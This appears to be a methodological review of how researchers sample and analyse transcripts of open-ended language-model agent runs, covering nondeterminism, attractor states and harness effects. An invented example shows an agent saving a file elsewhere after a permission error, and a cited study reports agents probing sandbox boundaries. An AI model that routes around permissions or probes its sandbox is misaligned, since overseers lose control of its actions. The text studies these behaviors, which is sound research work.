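# Sampling and automated transcript analysis for open-ended agent runs

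## Open-ended agent runs and the records they leave

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model take actions as well as write text. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then outputs its next request. Most agents work on an assigned task. In an open-ended run, the agent gets no task, or an instruction so loose that it must choose what to do. In both cases the software records the prompts, the model's outputs and the results of its actions. Researchers study the records of open-ended runs to learn what agents do with little or no direction. A single run may be unrepresentative, and a large set of records takes too long to read by hand. Researchers therefore run the same setup many times, which is called sampling here, and use software, including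 other language models, to read and label the records, which is called automated transcript analysis.

### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only takes in text and generates more, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits. Some papers call all or part of the harness a scaffold. The harness first sends the model a text that usually contains standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools and, if there is one, the task. The model replies with some text and a tool request in a format the harness can recognize. The harness executes the request, adds both the request and its result to the text, and sends everything back. One model output, usually with one action, is a turn. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished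 or the harness reaches a limit on turns, tokens, time or money. A run is the whole execution from start to stop.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the loop in symbols. Let $C_k$ be the text that the model receives at turn $k$, $G_k$ its output and $R_k$ what the tools return. The text for the next turn is then

$$C_{k+1} = C_k \oplus G_k \oplus R_k$$

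where $\oplus$ joins texts end to end. At every turn the model therefore has the starting text $C_1$ and everything since in front of it, its own earlier outputs included. This holds for harnesses that only ever add text. Many working products shorten or summarize the older parts once the text grows too long, and the model then continues from an edited version of its own history.

An open-ended run uses the same machinery as a run with a task, but its starting text has no goal, so the agent has to supply one. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) makes this an explicit step. The harness prompts the model to write itself a task, runs the ordinary loop on it, and then has the model store a summary that later runs can read. Other setups have no such step, and the agent's choice of goal shows only in what it does. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a study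 of 2,400 runs, mostly gave agents a folder of public-service records and a sentence such as "Do what you want."

Without a task, an agent also has no obvious point at which to stop. Some agents quit after a few turns, and others continue until they reach the limit. A harness can even prevent the agent from stopping, as in the 18 runs in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), where the closing text of each cycle became the opening of the next. Open-ended runs also produce nothing to score. A researcher studying a coding agent can start with how often its patches pass their tests, but the only evidence from an open-ended run is the record and any files the agent left behind.

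### What a transcript contains

A transcript records, in order, a run's prompts, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and any model reasoning the provider exposes. The table below is an invented excerpt. The agent was told in its prompt that it had no assigned task, and it could use tools to list, read and write files or end the run.

| Turn | Visible reasoning | Tool call | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
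| 1 | Nobody has given me a task. I will see what is here. | List files | readme.txt, notes/, data/ |
| 2 | The readme may explain this folder. | Read readme.txt | "Temperature readings from the school roof, 2019 to 2023." |
| 3 | Long series often have gaps. I will check one year. | Read data/2021.csv | 365 rows, 14 of them empty |
| 4 | A note about the gaps could help someone. | Write notes/gaps.txt | Error: permission denied |
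| 5 | I cannot write there. I will use the main folder. | Write gaps.txt | Saved, 212 bytes |
| 6 | The note is complete. | Finish | Run ends |

Readers could still disagree about how to describe turn 5. One might say the agent got around a restriction, and another that it put a file where it was allowed to. Turn 5 also happened only because of a folder permission that the experimenter set, perhaps without thinking about it.

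A full record contains more than the turns. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. They warn that the inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each contribute instructions. This matters for open-ended runs because a stray line in a system prompt may be the closest thing the agent has to a goal. The record also includes metadata. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, list timestamps, token counts, model names and error codes, and sometimes lower-level events such as file operations and network requests. Visible reasoning is the least reliably available part, since a provider may release it in full, in summary or not at all.

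Transcripts get long. Kirgis and colleagues describe loops that range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps and millions of tokens. The British government's AI Security Institute collected 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting hacking exercises, and its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that many were as long as a novel. In a worked example by Dubois and colleagues, also on hacking exercises, each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, or about twenty novels at the usual rough rate of three-quarters of an English word per token. Their 400 attempts could therefore use up to a billion tokens in total. These figures all come from assigned work, but open-ended runs span a similar range, from the 50-turn cap that Kozachek and Srivastava set to agents that keep the same memory for months.

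### Why the same setup gives different runs

Run the same model twice with the same prompt, tools and files, and the two transcripts will usually differ. Most of the reason lies in how a model produces text. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ that could come next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

After scoring the possible next tokens, the model picks one by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. The temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favors higher-scoring tokens. If one token scores a single point above another, the draw favors it by about 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1 and by about 148 to 1 at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and takes the top token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*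 (2026) tested two small and by now old models at temperature 0.7 and found that almost every repeat of a prompt gave a new answer.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. The same seed and exactly the same arithmetic produce the same draws, and so the same text. Researchers also use "seed" loosely, and "15 seeds" often means fifteen repeats of one setup, whether or not anyone could replay them.

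Temperature 0 removes random sampling, but the same prompt can still produce different texts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a model was asked a thousand times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and it produced 80 different texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference that small is enough to change which one is chosen.

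The researchers then fixed the order of the additions, and all thousand texts came out identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this fix for a widely used model server. The server accepts a seed with each request, so runs above temperature 0 can also repeat exactly, but it runs about 34% slower on average. Someone who hosts the model and controls the tools can therefore replay a run exactly. Someone who uses a model through a company's servers depends on what the company offers, and a live website or a slow command can still make the repeated run differ.

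Whether a model writes "Queens" or "New York City" hardly matters in a single answer, but it can matter in an agent run, because every output becomes part of the next input. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on assigned coding tasks and looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task diverged. For one model, the median was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. The runs diverged within the first 1% of their length, so temperature 0 delayed divergence but did not prevent it.

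In one pair of runs, both at temperature 0, the task was to repair a piece of Django, a toolkit for building websites. The two runs matched for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one began a sentence about searching for a particular class, and the other began a sentence about checking the source code. The first agent then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

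Bjarnason and colleagues chose that pair because it ended in opposite results, so it doesn't show how often early differences change the outcome. Many must have no effect on it, since the share of tasks solved changed by only a few percentage points from one pass through the benchmark to the next. Open-ended runs have no task text to steer them towards a common end, so there is reason to expect their differences to grow larger. Yet runs can differ in every sentence and still be similar in the kinds of things they do. Changkun (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, repeatedly gave an agent a clean computer and no goal, expecting the results to look random, and reports that they did not. Kozachek and Srivastava likewise found that one model's outputs tended to resemble each other more than they resembled other models' outputs.

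### Why researchers study runs without a task

That regularity is the main reason to study open-ended runs. An assignment explains most of what an agent does and hides the agent's own habits, which may show when the assignment is removed. When Nachkov and colleagues let the small model set its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for perfect and square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and the model probably produced them because they appeared many times in its training data.

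Studying open-ended runs is also useful in practice, because agents at work regularly reach a point where nobody has told them what to do next. Szeider mentions idle periods, ambiguous tasks and recovery from errors, and Kozachek and Srivastava have in mind office instructions that amount to "have a look at the proposals". All three researchers decline to treat such runs as evidence of what a model wants or even of an inner life, though some readers do.

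It is hard to tell whether the habits belong to the model, because an agent without a task still has a prompt. Szeider's prompt told agents that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so exploration in those transcripts is weak evidence that the model explores spontaneously. Nachkov and colleagues' agent did not look through the files around it unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and with that encouragement it often got stuck rereading the same files.

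The same problem affects the AI Village, a public project in which models from several companies each operate a computer and share a group chat. In October 2025 AI Digest, which runs the project, announced a week without a goal. Its summary of that week calls the goals the agents chose "wildly diverse", but the opening message had suggested that they not all pick the same one.

An agent's tools and surroundings affect its behavior as much as the wording of its prompt does. In May 2026, Fortune reported on simulated societies of ten agents each and described the one run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the most socially stable. The builders had supplied a town hall, a police station, scarce resources, laws against theft and more than 120 tools, some for voting. The agents' votes were in some sense their own, but the idea of holding votes came from the setup. Comparing models in the same world can still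 be informative, but it only shows how they differ in that world and under that prompt. Kozachek and Srivastava found that even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change how often a behavior appears.

### What one transcript can establish

The best-known episode from the AI Village concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that was pursuing a loosely worded goal in 2025. For about two weeks it acted as if it were trapped, and it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The organizers concluded that it kept misclicking. The transcript shows that this can happen, but provides little evidence of how often, in which models or why. The Village ran one copy of each model with one continuing memory, and the organizers ask whether a fresh copy would behave the same way, since this one had been filling its notes with reports of faulty software. The cause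 might lie in the model, those notes, an interface that required precise clicking, or the other agents in the chat. The organizers call the project "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment", and the same is true of almost any transcript that people share. Estimating a rate, meaning the share of runs in which a behavior occurs, requires defining the behavior, holding the setup fixed, repeating the run often enough, and labeling every transcript with equal care.

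## Turning a striking transcript into a claim that can be counted

People may conclude from a striking transcript that a model can behave in some way, that it does so at a certain rate, that it does so more often than another model, or that something in particular makes it do so. These claims need different evidence. Anthropic's experiments with pairs of Claude models are a useful example because the company has run them more than once and other researchers have quoted the numbers, sometimes incorrectly.

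Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the *System Card* (2025), describes conversations between two copies of Opus 4. Each began with little more than a sentence such as "You have complete freedom". In one transcript, which the company presents as representative, the copies greet each other, discuss consciousness, grow increasingly grateful, and end up exchanging "Namaste", folded-hands emoji and stage directions for silence. The company called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. The copies had no task, but they were talking to each other rather than using tools. The results therefore apply to tool-using agents only by analogy, though the problems of counting are the same.

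### Four claims and the evidence they need

One transcript can show that a behavior is possible, provided that it is genuine and the model had no help, but help is easy to overlook. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) draws a warning from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But researchers in that field wrote down the feats that impressed them most and did not ask whether such combinations might turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs. Similarly, a line in the prompt may cue a language model's behavior, and a striking phrase may have turned up by chance among thousands of turns.

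Calculating a rate requires all the runs from one setup, including the dull ones. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability (what a system can do) from propensity (what it tends to do). If someone asked the model for mystical poetry, the transcript shows only capability. Counting how often such poetry appears in runs where nobody asked for it gives evidence of propensity, but only under that prompt. The resulting rate has a margin of error (a confidence interval) that depends on the number of runs.

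To claim that a behavior is more common in one model than in another, a researcher has to run both models in the same setup and label both sets of transcripts by the same definition. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate copies of themselves on the same 20 controversial topics. They converted every reply into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and each model's final replies formed a separate cluster. The assigned roles of supporter and opposer might have produced those clusters, so they also ran the debates with two neutral discussants. They repeated some of the original debates with three seeds as well, and the replies still clustered by model. The comparison is sound because only the model changes, but debates on set topics are poor evidence of what models talk about when free to choose.

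A claim about cause needs an experiment that changes only the suspected cause. Bowman and Fish, two Anthropic researchers, explain in the interview *Claude Finds God* that successive Claude models differ in their training data, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of it, so comparing these models reveals little about where the bliss state came from.

In one variation, Anthropic let the copies end the conversation. It reports that they did so after about seven turns, typically after discussing consciousness and thanking each other but before anything spiritual. This suggests that having to continue is part of the cause of the spiritual talk. It also fits Bowman's description, in which the copies reach a natural stopping point, become grateful and then drift into bliss. But Anthropic gives no count for these conversations, and a short conversation has less time to reach any late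 stage. Giving the copies a new topic every five turns, while keeping the total length the same, would help show whether the cause is running out of things to say or the length of the conversation.

Even a careful study can leave the cause of a result unclear. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let seven models talk to copies of themselves and then sent them harmful requests. Safe responses increased more after conversations that had reached the bliss state. But those conversations came mostly from the Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models, while most of the others came from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3, so the difference may be due to the models. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. The researchers do not attribute the increase in safe responses to the bliss state.

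### What to count, and out of how many

A researcher can count turns, runs, conversations or models, and the choice of unit can reverse a result. In 200 conversations between copies of Opus 4, Anthropic found more spiral emoji than folded-hands emoji on average (15.0 per conversation against 13.1), but the folded hands appeared in 42.5% of conversations and the spiral in only 16.5%. One conversation contained 2,725 spirals, about nine-tenths of the 3,000 total implied by the average.

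The safest unit to count is usually whatever the researcher started afresh each time. Turns within a run are not separate evidence, because each turn depends on the ones before it, and neither are the two speakers in a conversation. Two hundred conversations of 30 turns are therefore 200 observations, not 6,000. If the claim is about language models in general, even the conversation is too small a unit. Lopez-Sola and colleagues treat each model as one subject and its repeated answers as repeated measurements of that subject. They add that their eight models are not fully independent, because they share training data and methods.

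The denominator is the number of units in which the behavior could have occurred. Runs that crashed at the start should normally come out, under a rule written beforehand. Runs that the agent chose to end early should normally stay in, because stopping is one of the things an agent without a task may do. Length matters too. Suppose a behavior had the same small chance $q$ of starting at every turn, independently of the other turns. The chance of seeing it at least once in $T$ turns would be

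$$1-(1-q)^T$$

With $q$ at 1%, the probability is about 26% for 30 turns and 40% for 50. Real turns are not independent, but the probability still rises with the number of turns, so a rate "within 50 turns" should not be treated as comparable to a rate "within 30 turns".

Two readers should be able to apply the definition the same way. It should refer to what is visible in the transcript, state how much of it is enough, and settle the likely borderline cases. Lopez-Sola and colleagues, for example, used a language model to place each conversation in one of six phases, the last of which, "symbolic compression", is marked by very short prose and repeated symbols. A conversation that is only winding down with farewells looks much the same, so they accepted the last phase only if the conversation had already spent a sustained stretch in the later phases, and otherwise gave it a lower label. A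 full study collects such rules in a codebook.

### One model, several percentages

Published figures for Claude Opus 4 range from about 13% to nearly 100%. Most come from the 2025 card. Another comes from a later experiment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models, opening with different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The 2026 card shows the topic percentage for Opus 4 only as a bar in a chart. The approximate figure of 35% comes from a reading of that bar in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial page of notes on the card.

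| Figure for Opus 4 | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | The copies explore consciousness, self-awareness or their own existence | Open-ended conversations, 2025 |
| "Most" | The copies turn to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by turn 30 | Open-ended conversations, 2025 |
| About 13% | The model enters the bliss state within 50 turns | Audit interactions with an assigned task or role, 2025 |
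| About 35% | Consciousness is the main topic | Open-ended conversations, 2026 |

The figures of 90–100% and 35% can both be right, because two copies may discuss consciousness early on and then spend most of the conversation on something else. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations that Anthropic analyzed in 2025, about 96 times on average, but these counts don't show what each conversation was mainly about. The prompts also differed between the two years, so some of the gap may come from the prompts rather than the definition.

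The 13% figure comes from audits, in which another language model gives the model under test a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, to see how it behaves. In one audit meant to bring out dangerous behavior, Opus 4 went from planning "Darknet nodes" to writing "The gateless gate stands open". The 13% rate is well below the open-ended figures, but it is arguably more surprising because the model had been given a task or role.

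Figures also change as papers repeat them. Ko and Geiping apply "upward of 90%" to the whole progression from philosophy through gratitude to an exchange of symbols. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports the bliss ending in "virtually all trials". Anthropic's card gives 90–100% as the share of conversations that explored consciousness, and uses "most" for the spiritual stage. The stronger version has some support in the interview, where Fish recalls that "basically all" of an early batch ended in something like bliss. But that is one researcher's impression after a night of reading transcripts, with no definition or count, and it should not be used to support a percentage that measured something else.

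The 2026 experiment avoids part of this confusion by reporting topics and endings separately. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Anthropic found that 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations ended in the bliss pattern, while none did for models from the 4.5 generation onward. Most conversations dwindled to single emoji for Sonnet 4.6 (66%) and Opus 4.6 (57%), while 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why they could not end.

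Some of the fall from 72% to under 5% may depend on where the categories are divided. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations were labeled "uncertainty", but the copies were mostly uncertain about their own experience. The 2025 description covered "the nature of their own existence and experience", so many of these conversations would probably count as being about consciousness under that wording.

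Different definitions may also explain an apparent contradiction over Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bliss pattern had supposedly vanished from that generation of models, yet Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 reached bliss in the first half of its conversations and stayed there. They ran five conversations of 60 messages, told each copy in a prompt that it was an AI agent in dialogue with another, and counted any "spiritual/meditative convergence". Anthropic describes the pattern as long runs of capital-letter affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, so a quiet, meditative exchange would count as bliss only under the first definition. The easiest test is to apply both definitions to both sets of transcripts before swapping prompts and conversation lengths between the studies.

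### Finding a hypothesis and testing it

Most definitions start with somebody reading transcripts and noticing something. Dubois and colleagues call this exploratory analysis, which uses existing logs, and contrast it with hypothesis-driven analysis, in which researchers create logs to answer a specific question. In their worked example, on hacking exercises, they wanted to learn why a model was scoring badly. They read some of its failures, noticed that it often declined to take key steps, and only then narrowed the question to refusals.

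Exploring transcripts helps a reader find patterns worth counting, but a pattern has to be tested on different transcripts from the ones that suggested it, because the reader has already shaped the definition to fit those. Checking many patterns also makes it likely that one will look unusual by chance. If 20 independent traits each had a 5% chance of looking unusual by accident, the chance that at least one would do so would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

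The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, from February 2026, is a good example of exploratory work. Its author ran self-conversations from five opening prompts per model and described the endings as "roughly consistent", without giving rates. GPT-5.2 kept designing procedures and frameworks. When the author forbade this in the system prompt, a branching decision procedure still appeared by turn 22. The author also tested saved versions of the open model OLMo from different stages of training. By a late stage of reinforcement learning, four out of five conversations had become what the post calls "pure zen".

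That last observation suggests that reinforcement learning pushes this model toward meditative endings. Four out of five is too few to establish this, and the author chose the label after reading the conversations. To test the idea, a researcher would define "zen" in writing, choose one early and one late version, fix the prompts and the number of runs, and count only new conversations. If new runs cost too much, keeping half of the existing transcripts unread until the test serves much the same purpose.

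Fresh runs sometimes overturn an anecdote. Bowman and Fish had both seen strange conversations between Claude copies circulating online, including two styles that looked equally real in the transcripts. Fish suspected that the blissful conversations were largely the result of steering, but still got them with prompts meant to lead the models as little as possible. Bowman tried to reproduce the other style, a sort of end-times prophecy written to look like a computer terminal, and got almost none, even with prompts that encouraged it.

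### Rewriting a loose claim

After reading one long open-ended run, someone might claim that "the agent becomes philosophical when left alone". To count how often this happens, they would have to decide what almost every word in the claim means.

| Words | Decision |
|---|---|
| The agent | One named model version in one harness, with tools to list, read and write files |
| Left alone | A fixed prompt stating that there is no task; at most 50 turns; the agent may finish earlier |
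| Philosophical | A turn in which the agent writes at least two sentences of its own about consciousness, existence or what it is |
| Becomes | At least three such turns in the second half of the run, and more than in the first half |
| When | A comparison with runs that differ only in having a task |

The researcher also has to settle borderline cases. Text that the agent copies from a file does not count as philosophical, and neither does a remark that it has been given nothing to do. A run that the agent ends at turn 4 cannot have three philosophical turns in its second half, so it counts as a "no" and stays in the denominator. The researcher reports separately how many runs ended that early. The task in the comparison runs has to keep the agent busy for a similar number of turns. Otherwise those runs would have fewer chances to turn philosophical, and the comparison would partly measure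 run length.

Restated for a new set of runs that excludes the one that prompted the idea, the claim becomes: "Of 100 runs without a task, X% became philosophical by this definition, compared with Y% of 100 runs that differed only in having a task." The results could now prove it wrong. If X were 30 and Y were 28, the agent would become philosophical fairly often, but there would be little evidence that the lack of a task contributed.

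## Fixing the prompt, tools and environment before running

The invented study compares 100 runs that have a task to 100 runs that don't, using setups that are otherwise identical. Keeping them identical takes care, because a run depends on many settings that are easy to leave at the software's defaults. The researcher should therefore write down the setup before the first run. A record for this study might read as follows.

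| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text of everything the model sees at the start, including lines the harness adds |
| Tools | List, read and write files; finish. No way to contact a person |
| Files | The same 12 files at the start of every run; only the agent can change them |
| Memory | Empty at the start; nothing carries over between runs |
| Limits | 50 turns and 4,000 tokens per output; the prompt does not mention the limits |
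| Sampling | Temperature 0.7 for all runs |
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the runs |
| Intervention | None, by people or by automatic messages |

The harness determines most of these settings. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compared harnesses on medical tasks, and each harness had its own prompts, tool formats, retry and stopping rules, output limits and sampling settings. Changing any of these can create or hide a behavior.

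### The public-service study

Kozachek and Srivastava ran the same models in two environments and varied the wording of the prompts, which shows how much a result can depend on the setup. They built four folders of synthetic records, each modeled on a recurring job: running a round of participatory budgeting (in which residents help decide how a city spends money), staffing hospital wards for a quarter, compiling a college course catalog, and monitoring waterways for a season. A specialist in each field checked that the folder was plausible. The records contained matters an employee might act on, such as pending reviews, gaps in the data, and inequalities visible only by comparing files.

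Three of the prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." The fourth asked for a short text file summarizing the files in the directory. Ten models ran under each prompt in each scenario with 15 seeds, at temperature 0.7 and for up to 50 turns:

$$10 \times 4 \times 4 \times 15 = 2{,}400 \text{ runs}$$

For comparison, the researchers used 1,000 earlier runs of the same models with the same prompts in a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) that contained no public-service records.

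Nothing in the folders changed unless the agent changed it, so no outside event during a run could have prompted the agent's actions. In a real office, files appear, colleagues reply and deadlines move, and the transcript alone may not show whether the agent would have acted anyway. In these folders, the agent can learn about people and deadlines only from files it opens. Differences between runs must come from the model, the prompt, the starting files or chance. The disadvantage is that an agent that acts mainly in response to events will look passive.

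Agents read the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs but produced something in only 18.7%, counting files, other artifacts and tasks they set themselves. When given an explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%, so in at least 36% of those runs they produced something without reading the records. This measure of production is generous, since it counts even an empty file. Of the 305 open-ended runs in which agents wrote a file, 37% yielded only filler, such as a file saying "hello world".

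The next table compares the open-ended runs in the two environments, counting only the first 50 turns of each.

| | With records | Without records |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,800 | 750 |
| Runs that produced something | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Boundary-probing turns per run | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Turns per run spent re-reading files | 17.7 | 13.9 |

The difference in production is small enough to be due to chance, but it combines large changes in opposite directions. With records, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 10.7% to 32.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%.

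Boundary probing, or testing what the environment permits, mostly consisted of reasoning about Python modules that the sandbox blocked in these scenarios, with few attempts to escape. It fell by about 60% when records were present, and the fall remained when the researchers left out the models most likely to distort it. Relevant material may make probing less likely, or agents with more files to read may have fewer of their 50 turns left for anything else. A folder with equally many files but no meaningful content would help separate these explanations.

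The researchers also checked whether the sandbox ranks models in the same order as the scenarios do. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.79 for production, and the same three models ranked highest in both environments. But six of the ten models produced nothing in the sandbox, so it could not rank them against each other, even though one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, produced something in 18.3% of its scenario runs. The correlation for reading was only 0.19. The sandbox had just two files beyond the introductory ones, compared with nine to eleven in the scenarios, so it was a poor test of whether a model reads what is available.

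The 2,400 runs cost about $120, or $0.05 each. Testing one model on one scenario takes 60 runs, which cost about $3 and take roughly two hours if done one after another. The price was low partly because most of the models were small or old by November 2026. Four had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the panel's Claude model dated from May 2025. Agents built on newer models may well act more often. In 600 further runs, the prompt was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the original models worked on a pending matter in 3.1% of their runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4, did so in 87%.

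### The wording of the prompt

Kozachek and Srivastava wrote two alternatives to "Do what you want." and two to "You have no assigned task." In a first pilot of 80 sandbox runs, one model's boundary probing fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1. This was several times larger than the average effect of adding the records. The 60% reduction therefore holds for the main study's prompts, and might be larger, smaller or absent under others.

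They then tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in the four scenarios, with ten runs for each combination of model, wording and scenario, which gave 320 runs in 32 cells. The kind of outcome stayed the same, in that any files Llama wrote were filler and any files Qwen wrote were not. The production rates varied a great deal, and Llama's ranged from 30% to 100%. Qwen's was 30% or lower in 15 of its 16 cells and 50% in the other.

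With ten runs per cell, chance alone can move a rate by tens of points, but it is unlikely to explain all of the differences between wordings. Across the four scenarios, Llama produced something in 17 of 40 runs after "No task has been assigned to you." and in 32 of 40 after "There is currently no task for you to complete." In the education scenario, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original "Do what you want.", in none under one rewording and in all under the other. A researcher who tried only one wording could therefore have reported a very different rate from one who tried another.

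Szeider's prompt supplied subject matter as well as the idea of exploring. In it, Szeider told agents that they "exist in cycles" and have a database of memories. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 later proposed that its consciousness might be "punctuated, cycle-based, memory-integrated". The agent elaborated the idea, but the references to cycles and memory came from the prompt. Before treating a recurring theme as the model's own, a researcher can search the starting text for the same words and run the agent again without them.

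Using several prompt wordings chosen beforehand is a better safeguard than looking for one neutral wording. The researcher can report the result for each and limit the main claim to what holds under all of them. For Llama, the main claim would be that it writes filler, without a single figure for how often.

### Tools and the actions they leave out

When an agent lacks a tool for something it would otherwise do, the transcript may misrepresent its behavior. The agents in the public-service study could list, read, write and extend files, create folders, run restricted Python code and finish, but they could not ask a user anything. In 32.4% of the open-ended scenario runs, the agent stated in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. A person in an office would have asked a colleague, but the agent could only work without an answer, stop, or continue to the limit. Many runs that the study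 recorded as inaction might therefore have begun with a question if the agent could have asked one. Kozachek and Srivastava list this among their limitations.

When agents have a way to ask for clarification, how often they use it can depend on the harness. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses, 20,160 runs in all, on tasks that mostly had something missing or ambiguous. When the instructions were incomplete, agents in one harness asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Request rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mainly because of that one harness.

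The way a model can exit also affects how often it does. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave a conversation: calling a tool, writing a particular string, or answering a question about whether they wanted to continue. Models left between 0.28% and 32% of real users' conversations, depending on the model and the method. The order of the question's two options also affected the results, so the researchers reported both orders. An agent's "finish" action raises the same problem. If one harness offers "finish" as a tool and another ends the run whenever an output contains no tool request, the two will count different things as stopping.

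A missing tool can also make an agent look more speculative. In one of Szeider's runs, an agent using OpenAI's o3 wrote a simulation to test an idea about ant colonies but had no tool for running code, so it predicted the results and looked for bugs by reasoning alone. The transcript is therefore not evidence that the model prefers thought experiments to real ones.

The available tools also affect how groups of agents behave. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, placed fifty agents with invented personas and no goal in a world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. When the researchers left only the public feed, the agents formed larger cliques and more lasting pairs. Someone who saw only that version might have attributed this to the models' sociability rather than to the platform.

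Changing the whole harness can change whether a model appears hasty or passive. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested agents on assigned cases in which they had to investigate before acting. On one version of the cases, moving the model GLM to a different harness lowered its rate of acting too early from 0.66 to 0.29 and raised its rate of never acting from 0.01 to 0.37. The total failure rate hardly changed.

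Changing the harness can also change how models rank. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how well four models followed banking rules on assigned tasks. One model came first when the harness included a reviewer (93.6% of cases correct) and last when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). Neighboring models' margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but a ranking from one harness is still weak evidence about the ranking in another.

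### Memory

If an agent keeps notes between runs, each run starts from a different place and the runs are no longer independent. Gaps in the notes can be enough to cause a behavior. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues studied sometimes saved the result of a task but not the task itself, or saved nothing, and then set itself the same task in the next run. A reader who saw only the list of tasks might conclude that the model was fixated on the repeated ones. The tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged the agent to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

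To measure the influence of memory, Alisch and colleagues replaced the memories of twenty agents with those of one agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona. The recipients kept their own personas. On a set of personality tests, their scores moved about 60% of the way toward the donor's. This figure comes from a single donor, so it may not hold for others.

The effect on live behavior could be more drastic. In a 24-hour continuation of one world, an agent took 49 actions in its normal state but none when it carried the memory and conversation history of an agent that had fallen silent. The model and persona were the same both times. Anyone studying what a model does without a task should therefore start every run from the same saved memory, usually an empty one, and keep a copy. To study how behavior develops over weeks, memory has to persist, and the whole sequence that shares it counts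 as one run.

### Turn limits and failed outputs

A turn limit can hide behavior that appears late in a run, and it affects models unequally. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested computer-using agents on assigned tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Claude Opus 5 reached the limit in 0.5% of rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2%. Doubling the limit raised Gemini's pass rate from 3.0% to 13.0%, but 44.1% of its rounds still ended at the limit because Gemini spent many of the extra steps repeating commands and rereading files. A longer limit helps an agent that works slowly more than one that repeats itself. A time limit also affects models unequally, because a model on a slow server gets fewer turns.

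In the public-service study, 80.3% of the open-ended runs reached the turn or time limit without the agent writing a file. The study calls these runs idle, but in most of them the agent was active, mainly reading, and some agents might have written something later. These runs show only that the agent wrote nothing within the limit.

The sandbox runs had a limit of 100 turns and the scenario runs a limit of 50. To compare the two environments, Kozachek and Srivastava kept only the first 50 turns of each sandbox run and recalculated every rate with the same labeling rules.

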